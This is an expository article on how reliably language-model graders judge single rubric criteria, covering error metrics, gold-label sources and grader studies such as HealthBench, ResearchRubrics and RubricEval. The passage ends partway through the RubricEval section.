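# How reliably language models judge whether a single criterion is met

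## What a criterion verdict is and how its accuracy is measured

Rubric-based grading is a method for scoring what a language model writes. For each task, a person or a model lists criteria for what a good response should contain and avoid. A second language model then reads the response and decides whether it meets each criterion. The method is used for tasks such as medical advice or financial analysis, where no program can check a final answer. Developers use the scores to compare and train models, and both uses depend on how often the yes-or-no decisions are right.

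A criterion is a written statement that a response either meets or does not meet. The criteria for one task, usually with weights, make up its rubric. The model that applies them is the grader (often called a "judge" or "verifier" in papers), and its decision on one criterion for one response is a verdict. Researchers check whether a verdict is right by comparing it with a gold label, an answer they trust more than the grader's, usually because an expert supplied it.

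### From verdicts to scores and rewards

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, reproduce a message from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. A user's friend has eaten peanuts, his throat is swelling and he has trouble breathing, and the user asks whether over-the-counter medicine will do. A small rubric for this message might read:

- The response tells the user to call emergency services immediately (weight 5).
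- The response tells the user to use an epinephrine injector if one is available (weight 3).
- The response tells the user to give an antihistamine tablet (weight −4).

The last of these is a negative criterion. It describes a fault, so "met" counts against the response. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, adds up the weights of the met criteria, divides by the sum of the positive weights and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose a response sends the user to the emergency services, leaves out the injector and recommends the tablet. The right verdicts are met, unmet and met, and the score is (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.125. If the grader overlooks the tablet, the score is five times as high, at 5 / 8, or 0.625.

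Other groups calculate the score differently. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for each fault the response avoids and divide by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The same response then scores 5 / 12, and an empty response scores 4 / 12 because it recommends nothing. *V-Rubrics* (2026) words its "pitfall" criteria as things to avoid, so "met" always counts in the response's favour. These conventions affect how to interpret an error rate. A grader biased towards "met" is generous on positive criteria and harsh on negative ones, unless the negative ones follow the *V-Rubrics* wording.

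Graders also differ in what they read and what they return. Tkachenko and colleagues give the grader the response and one criterion, without the user's message, and ask for a single word. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), the grader receives the message, the response and the whole rubric, and returns a list of verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch make a separate call for each criterion and allow the grader to answer that it cannot assess the criterion.

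A benchmark score is usually the average of such task scores over all tasks. In training, the score of a single response becomes its reward. The model in training is the policy, and reinforcement learning adjusts it so that responses with high rewards become more likely. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria in this way for medicine and science. Much of this work relies on group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, in which the policy writes several responses to the same prompt and the method compares them with one another. In the set-up of Tkachenko and colleagues there are eight, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

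advantage = reward − mean reward of the group

(Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation.) A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Grader errors affect the advantages when they change the differences between rewards within the group. For example, if all eight responses to the peanut message should receive 0.125 because each recommends the tablet, but the grader misses the tablet in one, that response receives 0.625. The group average is then 0.1875, and the advantages are +0.44 for that response and −0.06 for each of the others. The policy learns to prefer one of eight equally bad answers. If the grader had missed the tablet in all eight, the errors would have cancelled and the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

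### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical set of 100 criteria, 80 are met according to the gold labels. The grader accepts 78 of those 80 and rejects 8 of the 20 unmet ones.

| | Gold label: met | Gold label: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: met | 78 true positives (TP) | 12 false positives (FP) | 90 |
| Verdict: unmet | 2 false negatives (FN) | 8 true negatives (TN) | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

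Accuracy is the share of right verdicts, (TP + TN) / 100, which comes to 86%. That sounds respectable, and yet 12 of the 20 failures, or 60%, pass. Two rates keep the two kinds of error apart:

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN) = 78 / 80 = 0.975

specificity = TN / (TN + FP) = 8 / 20 = 0.40

This grader is lenient, with far more false positives than false negatives. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of its true positive and true negative rates, is 0.69. A grader that accepted everything would reach 80% accuracy on these criteria but a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as flipping a coin.

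The F1 score for "met" is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), or 156 / 170 = 0.92. It leaves out the true negatives, so it barely reflects the grader's weaker performance on "unmet". The F1 score for "unmet" is 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN), or 16 / 30 = 0.53. Macro F1 is the average of the two scores, 0.73.

Cohen's kappa accounts for agreement by chance, which is common when two raters both say "met" most of the time. The grader marks 90% of criteria as "met", and 80% have a gold label of "met", so the two would agree by chance on 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 74% of criteria.

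kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.46

Most of these numbers depend on the share of criteria that are met. In the next table, only that share changes, while the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed.

| Share of criteria met | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51.5% | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
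| 50% | 68.8% | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| 80% | 86.0% | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 95% | 94.6% | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Accuracy on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on another with easier or harder responses. For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* for using balanced accuracy as the main measure. They describe two graders on a test set of 1,000 items, 8.3% of which contain a violation. The first grader catches 76% of violations and clears 85% of harmless items, while the second catches 57% and clears 92%. The second scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro F1, but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

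Collot and colleagues' deeper reason is that a grader scales the true difference between two models by Youden's J, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0.375 in the running example, so if one model truly meets 80% of criteria and another 60%, this grader reports 90% and 82.5%, reducing the gap from 20 points to 7.5. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks graders in the same order as J. In 100,000 simulated choices among three graders, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the grader that ranked models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% for macro F1 and 67.5% for plain accuracy. The simulation drew error rates evenly from the whole range between 0 and 1, so it included many graders worse than any a developer would consider, and the margins in practice could differ.

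Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a grader makes more often. A grader with the two rates exchanged, accepting 40% of the met criteria and rejecting 97.5% of the unmet, would also score 0.69 but would affect a benchmark or a policy quite differently, so the two rates are worth reporting separately. Collot and colleagues object to kappa because it measures agreement between raters, while the aim is accuracy against a known truth. That objection holds where the truth is known, but where the gold label is itself one person's opinion, agreement is about all that anyone can measure, and much of the literature reports kappa for this reason. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a higher kappa on yes-or-no data makes false findings rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

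Some graders give a probability that a criterion is met instead of a bare verdict. Such a grader is calibrated if, among all the criteria to which it assigns probability p, a share p is in fact met:

P(met | stated probability = p) = p, for every p

Expected calibration error, a common summary of calibration, groups criteria into bins by stated probability. Each bin has a gap between its average stated probability and the share of its criteria that are actually met, and the error is the average of these gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose the grader in the example assigned 0.9 to each of its 90 acceptances and 0.1 to each of its 10 rejections. Of the 90 accepted criteria, 78 are met (0.87), and of the 10 rejected, two are met (0.20). The error is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 0.04, which is small. The grader is well calibrated even though it accepts 60% of the unmet criteria, because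 calibration does not require the probabilities to separate met criteria from unmet ones.

### Correcting a raw pass rate

The grader in the example reports that 90% of criteria are met when the truth is 80%. With known error rates, one can undo this. The observed rate is a mixture of correct acceptances and false positives:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

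Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and for the example (0.90 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.975 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.375 = 0.80. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take this formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and apply it to language-model graders. The raw rate is too high whenever the true rate lies below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low above that point. For the example grader the point is 0.96, so it flatters nearly every model.

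In practice, the two error rates are estimated from a calibration set, a sample of responses with both human labels and grader verdicts. Because the formula divides by J, which is small for a weak grader, a weak grader magnifies any uncertainty in these estimates. If the 100 criteria in the example were the calibration set, the variance formula of Lee and colleagues would give the corrected 80% a margin of roughly ±14 percentage points at 95% confidence, even with unlimited new verdicts. Most of that margin comes from estimating specificity on only 20 unmet criteria. An expert who labelled 100 fresh criteria and ignored the grader would get a margin of about ±8 points. Lee and colleagues also found that correction did not beat using the human labels directly for any of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two responses, though it did on an easier benchmark.

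The correction requires sensitivity and specificity to sum to more than 1, which is true of any grader better than chance. It also requires both rates to be the same on the new data as on the calibration set. The share of met criteria can change, and Lee and colleagues count this as an advantage over rival methods, which become biased when it does. But a grader's error rates can vary with the style or length of a response, and a new model may write differently from the models in the calibration set. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so it reproduces any mistakes in them. Even without these problems, it corrects only the total. It implies that 12 of the 90 acceptances are wrong but doesn't identify them, so it cannot correct the reward for a single response.

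### Where gold labels come from

Everything so far treats the gold label as correct. The simplest source of labels is a single expert, but that expert's mistakes and personal standards are then treated as correct too. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a grader on RiceChem, a set of 1,240 student answers to chemistry questions with human grades on 27 criteria. On 819 held-out decisions, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human grade 639 times, or 78.0%. The remaining 180 may be model errors, human marking errors, or criteria that two careful markers would read differently, and one set of human grades isn't enough to distinguish these cases. A second opinion from a non-expert is of limited use. Tkachenko and colleagues, who were not experts, re-annotated 367 criteria from ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, and agreed with the expert labels at a kappa of only 0.28. GPT-5 mini reached 0.46 on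 the same criteria. The re-annotators may have lacked the subject knowledge, or the experts may have applied standards that aren't written in the criteria.

When several experts label the same item, their disagreements become visible and can be adjudicated by majority vote or discussion. This mostly removes individual mistakes, but not biases the experts share, and the final label doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or two to one. Dropping contested items gives cleaner labels but makes the test easier. Human disagreement also limits what any grader's score can show. The three frontier models that Mahmoud and colleagues use as a reference reach a macro F1 of 79 to 81 (out of 100) against human graders, which is within the range that people reach against each other on comparable benchmarks. Near that level, a higher score may only mean a better fit to particular annotators.

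Using agreement among strong models as the reference costs much less. Mahmoud and colleagues do this with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and call the panel a stronger reference, "not ground truth". Their caution is sound because models can share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three frontier graders from different companies on 400 pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. By the formula n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), three such graders provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. These graders chose between two responses, so the figure for single criteria could be higher or lower. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found shared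 errors in a small sample, where all four models tested were wrong on the same 6 of 46 difficult science questions. A grader that makes the same errors as the panel will appear more accurate than it is when measured against the panel.

The fourth source needs no annotators because the responses are built so that the correct verdicts are already known. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, assembled 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten statements. Each answer contains a random selection of the ten. Each missing statement is replaced, with probability 0.65, by a distractor, a sentence on the same sub-topic that asserts something else. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded the answers, and 180 of its outputs were usable. It was wrong on 4.7% of verdicts, almost always because it accepted a statement that was absent. It accepted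 10.4% of the absent statements and rejected 0.1% of the present ones. One answer about refrigerators never mentions a valve, but the grader accepted the statement that the refrigerant passes through an expansion valve. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, which is a problem for any correction that applies one pair of error rates to every criterion.

Constructed answers can be too easy to grade. Zhu's answers repeat the checklist sentences word for word, so grading them is closer to finding a sentence than to weighing a claim, and Zhu expects realistic rubrics to produce more errors. The way answers are constructed can also reveal their labels. In Zhu's set, longer answers tend to contain more of the statements (a correlation of 0.63). Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, examined five public label sets of response pairs and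 found that predictors with access only to surface form reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. A grader could do fairly well on such a set by relying on length or other surface features. A constructed answer may also fail to match its intended label. Rao and Callison-Burch generated 100 chatbot conversations along with their labels, and a second annotation pass over 50 of them agreed with those labels at a kappa of 0.69.

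### Consistent and wrong

Checking a grader against its own repeated verdicts is cheaper than collecting gold labels, but it exposes only the errors that vary from run to run. A grader that takes any number as satisfying "mentions the dosage" will probably make the same mistake every time. Tkachenko and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini both ways. Over eight repeated runs, its verdicts agreed with each other on 97.2% of criteria, a kappa of 0.94. Against expert labels on more than 3,400 pairs of response and criterion, its kappa was 0.58.

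Stability under rewording also does not establish accuracy. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims in two ways and had seven graders judge whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the register or layout and should not have changed the verdict. Others changed the right answer, for instance by deleting a hedge or widening the population, and human annotators confirmed the direction of the change. With the graders set to a comparable level of stability, 94.5% of verdicts stayed the same under the harmless edits, but only 31.9% changed when the right answer did. The edits were small by design and concern one kind of judgment, so the second figure is not a general estimate of grader accuracy, but it shows that stable graders can still miss most changes in the right answer.

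Statistics from educational testing offer another route that needs no gold labels. The best known is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, which measures how well the items of a test hang together:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

where K is the number of criteria, pⱼ the share of responses that meet criterion j, and s² the variance of the total scores. On Zhu's answers the coefficient was 0.5223 for the grader's verdicts. For the gold labels, which contain no errors at all, it was 0.5231. Someone who took 0.52 as the grader's reliability would be describing the answers, since a perfect grader earns the same figure. The match to two decimals was partly luck. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, and this grader's habit of erring repeatedly within one answer pushed it back up. In simulation, with the grader's error rate held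 at 4.7%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 merely by making the answers differ more in quality.

Two related statistics are similarly misleading when the question is whether an answer passes a fixed mark. On the error-free labels, where a perfect grader's actual accuracy is 1, the dependability index was 0.54 to 0.68 and Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85. The real grader's pass-or-fail decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time. Zhu recommends also computing any such statistic on gold labels, at least for a subset, and reporting the two values side by side.

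## HealthBench and other rubrics labelled by experts

When OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, it tested the benchmark's grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians on 34 criteria, each of which applies to many conversations. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), the data contain 60,896 yes-or-no labels from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one response paired with one criterion. The physicians answered "met" 77.0% of the time. Most cases (94.1%) have labels from exactly two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

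GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against these labels, clearly better than chance. With 77% of criteria met, a grader that accepted everything would score about 0.44, and one that marked a random 77% as met would score 0.50. GPT-4.1's score is also about what physicians achieve against each other. When one physician's labels are scored against another's, a disagreement rate of 22% implies a macro F1 of about 0.69 and a kappa of about 0.38. Borgohain and Mariathas put macro F1 between physicians at 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

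Like balanced accuracy, the figure doesn't show which way the grader errs. Suppose one grader accepts 90% of met criteria and rejects 50% of unmet ones, while another accepts 80% and rejects 67%. At HealthBench's share of met criteria, both score about 0.71, although the more lenient grader passes half of the unmet criteria and the stricter one passes a third.

The result does not carry over to other graders either. Tkachenko and colleagues used three graders to score the same set of answers from two trained models on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. The absolute scores depended heavily on the grader. The better model averaged 0.74 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 0.68 with GPT-5 mini and 0.57 with Claude Sonnet 5. But all three graders put it ahead of the other model by about three points.

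### Why the physicians disagreed

OpenAI attributed the disagreement to ambiguous criteria, ambiguous conversations and differences between physicians, such as their tolerance of risk. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure how much each source contributes. In their main model, the identity of the physician accounts for 2.4% of the variance in the labels, the identity of the criterion accounts for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depends on neither.

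They interpret that remainder as noise from physicians reacting differently to particular cases and from random variation in each physician's judgment. This overstates the noise, because the model has no term for the case. The remainder therefore also includes differences between responses that physicians agree on, such as when one response plainly meets a criterion and another plainly fails it. The disagreement rate can be used to separate these differences from the noise. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two physicians disagree, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up roughly 60% of the variance. Differences between responses that physicians agree on make up a little over 20%, not counting the variance explained by the criterion.

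Other parts of the analysis take disagreement itself as the outcome and look for features that predict it.

| Possible cause | What Borgohain and Mariathas found |
|---|---|
| A few unusually strict or lenient physicians | Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered disagreement by 0.06 percentage points |
| The criterion | Explains 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement |
| Evaluative wording in the criterion | More disagreement, but explains only about 1% |
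| Medical specialty of the case | No pair of specialties differed reliably |
| Quality of the response | Most disagreement on borderline responses; explains about 3% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation | 28.0% disagreement, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain; explains about 3% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty alone | 13.4% disagreement, no detectable effect |
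| Meaning of the text, as captured by embeddings | No better than chance at predicting disagreement |

The result for response quality is partly circular, because quality and disagreement are measured from the same labels. The 3% is what remains after correcting for this. The dataset also doesn't record physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer them from the cases each physician received, which weakens the test for specialty. They found no sign that physicians agree more within their own field, but they accept that they could have missed a real effect.

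The most useful finding is that physicians disagreed more when the conversation left out information, such as the patient's age in a question about a fever, but not when medicine itself had no settled answer. HealthBench's labels for the kind of uncertainty came from a separate group exercise among physicians, so they don't simply restate the disagreement. However, the comparison doesn't hold the criterion constant. Of the seven groups of cases in the data, those about seeking context had the most disagreement (30.0%), and criteria of that kind may be more common for conversations with missing information. Some of the effect could therefore come from criteria that are hard to apply.

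Most of the variation in disagreement remains unexplained. Some of it may be stable differences of opinion about particular cases, and some may be chance, since the same physician might answer differently on another day. No physician labelled the same case twice, so the data can't separate the two. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-read slides showing atypia, a borderline finding, agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. If physicians are anywhere near as inconsistent when they apply HealthBench criteria, much of the disagreement would remain even with a better rubric.

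### Whether disagreement sets a ceiling

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the score of 0.709 probably reflects a cap set by physician disagreement rather than a weakness of GPT-4.1. Whether such a cap exists depends on the gold label.

Consider first a gold label from one physician, chosen at random. Let q be the share of all physicians who would call a given case met. No grader can do better than to side with the majority, and it then matches the chosen physician with probability max(q, 1 − q). Two physicians disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which averages 0.22 across HealthBench. That average is compatible with quite different situations:

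- **Even splits.** Physicians divide 50–50 on 44% of cases and agree completely on the rest. The best possible grader then matches a single physician 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.5 = 78% of the time.
- **Mild splits.** Every case has a small minority of about 13%. The best possible grader then matches a single physician 87% of the time.

Any other pattern of disagreement gives a limit between these two, so the highest possible agreement with one expert is somewhere between 78% and 87%. The corresponding limits on macro F1 in the two situations are about 0.75 and 0.79. GPT-4.1 was therefore not far from the limit, though by this arithmetic it had some room to improve.

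If the gold label is instead the majority view of a large panel, and splits are mild, the ideal grader matches the label on every case, while an individual physician matches it on only 87%. A grader can therefore be more accurate than the typical expert. Agreement with individual physicians understates the grader's accuracy, because each physician's departures from the majority count as the grader's errors. It can still show that the grader is better than a typical physician, since the ideal grader matches a single physician 87% of the time and two physicians match each other only 78% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas mention a possible example from MedHELM, another medical evaluation, where a panel of models agreed with clinicians slightly better than clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 against 0.43 on a measure of reliability). They attribute this to the models' greater consistency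 rather than better judgment, and greater consistency alone is enough to produce such a result.

When experts split evenly, a vote produces an arbitrary answer that no grader can predict. Discussion might still resolve some of these cases. If two physicians disagree because they assumed different ages for the patient, they can agree on an age or rewrite the criterion, and a grader given the same instructions can follow them.

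We can't tell from HealthBench's labels which situation is closer to the truth, because with two physicians almost every disagreement is a one-to-one tie. Getting three or four more opinions on a sample of the ties would help. An easier step, which Borgohain and Mariathas recommend, is to report the grader's accuracy separately for cases where the physicians agreed and where they didn't. Errors on the cases where they agreed are much harder to attribute to the labels.

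### Deep research reports and a third grade

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. Human experts wrote and reviewed all of its 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria. They have strong backgrounds in science and engineering and chose subjects familiar to them, but they aren't specialists in each topic. Nine annotators labelled 303 reports from three commercial agents, and three graders then judged the same reports.

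Each criterion could be graded satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. For met/unmet verdicts, Sharma and colleagues counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". The table gives the range of macro F1 across the three agents.

| Grader | Met or unmet | Three grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.76 | 0.56–0.57 |

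Sharma and colleagues note that the met/unmet scores exceed HealthBench's 0.709. Macro F1 depends on the share of criteria that are met, so the higher scores aren't evidence of better grading. On ResearchRubrics the agents earned 49% to 62% of the available credit under strict grading, so "met" and "unmet" are more evenly balanced than on HealthBench, where 77% of criteria were met. The stricter of the two hypothetical graders above scored 0.71 at that 77% share. With the same error rates, it would score about 0.74 if 56% of criteria were met.

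The comparison with people suggests a different conclusion from HealthBench's. Sharma and colleagues report that the graders score at least 12 to 17 points below the best human agreement, which implies a human macro F1 of nearly 0.9. If that is right, the criteria are clear enough for people to agree on, and the remaining errors are mostly the graders'. However, the passage that gives the gap doesn't include how they measured human agreement, and the best agreement among annotators is a more demanding standard than the average. That figure is therefore not enough to conclude that this benchmark is so much clearer than HealthBench.

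The drop of almost 20 points with a third grade has several causes. One is that a grader that guesses in the right proportions scores 0.50 with two grades but only 0.33 with three. If we rescale Gemini 2.5 Pro's best scores, 0.76 with two grades and 0.57 with three, so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, they become 0.52 and 0.35. Chance therefore explains only part of the drop.

Merging two grades also erases every disagreement between them. If the expert's grade is "partially satisfied" and the grader's is "not satisfied", the pair counts as a mismatch with three grades but a match with two, even though neither verdict has changed. The experiment therefore shows that much of the disagreement involves the middle grade, but it doesn't test whether a grader judges more accurately when asked a yes-or-no question from the start.

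A lower macro F1 does not always mean a less accurate total score. ResearchRubrics gives half credit for partial satisfaction when it uses three grades and no credit when it uses two. Suppose the grader calls a criterion with weight 5 partially satisfied. If the expert calls it satisfied, the response loses 2.5 points with three grades and all 5 with two. If the expert calls it not satisfied, the response gains 2.5 undeserved points with three grades and none with two. Whether partial credit makes totals more accurate depends on which of these errors is more common. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad, and their three agents ranked the same with or without it.

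### Do finer scales help or hurt?

Results are similar for student answers. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, on answers from SciEntsBank, a collection of science questions with reference answers and human labels. With the labels "correct" and "incorrect", the model's accuracy was 76% and its kappa 0.51. With five labels, accuracy fell to 57% and kappa to 0.34. Kappa already subtracts chance agreement, so the extra labels made the task harder beyond reducing the chance of guessing correctly. The model most often confused "correct" with "partially correct", and it also called many irrelevant answers partially correct.

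Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, where they recommend a scale from 0 to 5. They asked twelve graduate students and six models to rate 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. They compared the average human rating with the average model rating using the intraclass correlation coefficient, which measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters and random error. A value of 1 is perfect agreement.

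| Scale | Agreement between human and model averages |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 |

Li and colleagues' result doesn't really conflict with the other two studies. They had no yes-or-no condition, so it can't show that a 0–5 scale is better than met/unmet verdicts. It also doesn't show that fewer grades are better. Raters could give fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale, so only the numerical range changed, and 0–100 did better than 0–10. The best range also varied by test. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 0–100 did best on a test of how similar two sentences are.

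The measures differ as well. A rating of 3.5 against a human 4 is a small error under an intraclass correlation, but accuracy, macro F1 and the kappa that Deng and colleagues report give no credit for near misses. A finer scale can easily produce fewer exact matches and still carry more information about quality. This doesn't apply in the same way to the five SciEntsBank labels, because some of them ("contradictory", "irrelevant") describe different kinds of answer rather than degrees of quality.

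Another difference is that Li and colleagues compared the average of a panel of models with the average of a panel of people, and averaging removes much of the individual variation. On the 0–5 scale, agreement between single models and the human average ranged from 0.60 to 0.82, below the model panel's 0.853.

Met/unmet verdicts therefore look sensible for criteria that describe something a response either contains or lacks, such as telling the user to call emergency services. When a criterion is a matter of degree, such as how well a report synthesises its sources, the expert and the grader may set different thresholds for "met", and the verdict doesn't show where either threshold lies. None of the three studies ran a proper test of this, which would have the same experts and graders judge the same criteria both as met/unmet and on a graded scale, then compare the errors in the final scores.

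### Professional tasks

Tkachenko and colleagues compared four graders with expert labels on more than 3,400 pairs of response and criterion from ProfBench, whose criteria require professional knowledge of subjects such as finance and physics. They tried two prompts, their own and ProfBench's.

| Grader | Kappa, Rubricon prompt | Kappa, ProfBench prompt | F1, Rubricon prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.581 | 0.549 | 0.802 |
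| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.580 | 0.582 | 0.791 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.560 | 0.556 | 0.777 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.556 | 0.533 | 0.785 |

The four models perform similarly. With this many pairs, a kappa has a margin of error of roughly ±0.03, so the table doesn't establish that any of them is best. It does show that a small, cheap model can do about as well as much larger ones on this task.

All four graders stay below 0.6. Random variation can't explain this for GPT-5 mini, the only grader that Tkachenko and colleagues ran repeatedly. Its verdicts were nearly identical over eight runs, so it mostly repeated the same disagreements with the experts. The graders may instead share systematic errors, or the labels may contain judgments that nobody could predict from the criterion and the response. Tkachenko and colleagues have some reason to suspect the labels. They left ProfBench's chemistry tasks out of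 their main experiments because the criteria were vague or hedged and demanded inconsistent numerical precision.

ProfBench has no labels from two experts on the same items, so the HealthBench calculation can't be repeated for it, and nobody can say how close a kappa of 0.58 is to the limit. The non-expert re-annotation doesn't settle this, because the relevant comparison is with a second expert. The re-annotated sample also seems to have been harder than average, since GPT-5 mini's kappa was lower on it than on the full set.

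RAND, a research organisation, has tested graders in specialist biology, though with a less direct measure. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) uses BioTAQ, a set of 48 questions and answers on laboratory techniques, each with 1 to 22 items to check. Three biologists with doctorates graded every answer, and the RAND team averaged their grades. The study also uses TwistDNA, in which biologists score an AI agent's attempts to order DNA on a scale from 0 to 6.

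On both tests they compared two ways of grading. In one, a single call applied the whole rubric and returned a total. In the other, a separate call gave a yes-or-no verdict on each item, and the verdicts were added up. The table shows the average distance from the experts' total as a share of the scale, so 0.12 is 1.2 points on a ten-point question.

| Grader | BioTAQ, one call | BioTAQ, item by item | TwistDNA, one call | TwistDNA, item by item |
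|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

Dev and colleagues recommend the single call as the default. On BioTAQ, the item-by-item method helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, which may mean that small models struggle to handle many items at once. Most of these differences are within the margins of error. On TwistDNA, the single call did better for every model, but the set contains only six distinct tasks, and one biologist graded each attempt.

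These are errors in total scores, and a total can be right even when some of the verdicts behind it are wrong. If a grader wrongly accepts one item out of ten and wrongly rejects another, the total is correct although a fifth of the verdicts are wrong. Conversely, a lenient grader's small errors add up because they all push the total the same way. The RAND figures are good evidence about the cost and accuracy of whole scores, but they don't measure how often a verdict on one biological criterion is right.

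## RubricEval and RuVerBench, two tests of graders on single criteria

Two benchmarks released in 2026 test graders on single verdicts rather than total scores. Each item consists of a task, a response, one criterion and a gold label. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) test graders on chat responses in *RUBRICEVAL*. They call this kind of judgment "far from solved", since GPT-4o is barely better than chance on their hard items. RuVerBench, which followed in June, tests graders on long research reports and the work of coding agents, where the best graders come close to human annotators. The two groups chose their items by nearly opposite rules, which explains much of the difference in their results.

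### How RubricEval selects disputed criteria

Pan and colleagues started with 4,273 instructions and 20,685 criteria from six existing benchmarks for instruction following. People had written or checked all the criteria. The instructions are of four kinds: single requests with several constraints, "compositional" requests with conditions or ordered steps, conversations over several turns, and conversations with a system prompt that sets the assistant's role or rules. For each instruction, one of nine open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters wrote a response. The responses are unedited, so they contain failures that models actually make, whereas some earlier tests of graders used deliberately spoiled responses.

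The selection and labelling then took three steps:

1. Four graders judged all the criteria for a response in one call. They came from OpenAI (GPT-4.1), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5), Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and DeepSeek (V3.2-Exp). If all four agreed on a criterion, Pan and colleagues discarded it.
2. The same four graders judged each remaining criterion separately and gave their reasons. If they now agreed, their shared verdict became the gold label and the item joined the easy set, which has 2,034 items.
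3. Two arbiters, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the graders' reasons on each criterion still in dispute and gave independent verdicts. If the arbiters agreed, their verdict became the gold label and the item joined the hard set, which has 1,452 items. If they disagreed, Pan and colleagues discarded the item.

The resulting 3,486 items are about a sixth of the original pool. Four capable graders at first disagreed on every one, even the "easy" ones.

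Models assigned all of these labels, so the labels' accuracy needs checking. Pan and colleagues developed the procedure on a separate set of 506 human-labelled items. Half were responses on which the graders had disagreed, and the other half were the same responses after GPT-4.1 had edited each one just enough to reverse its label.

| Method | Match with human labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Four graders, where all agree | 96.6% | 0.93 |
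| Majority of the four, where they disagree | 69.5% | 0.39 |
| o3 alone, where the four disagree | 79.9% | 0.60 |
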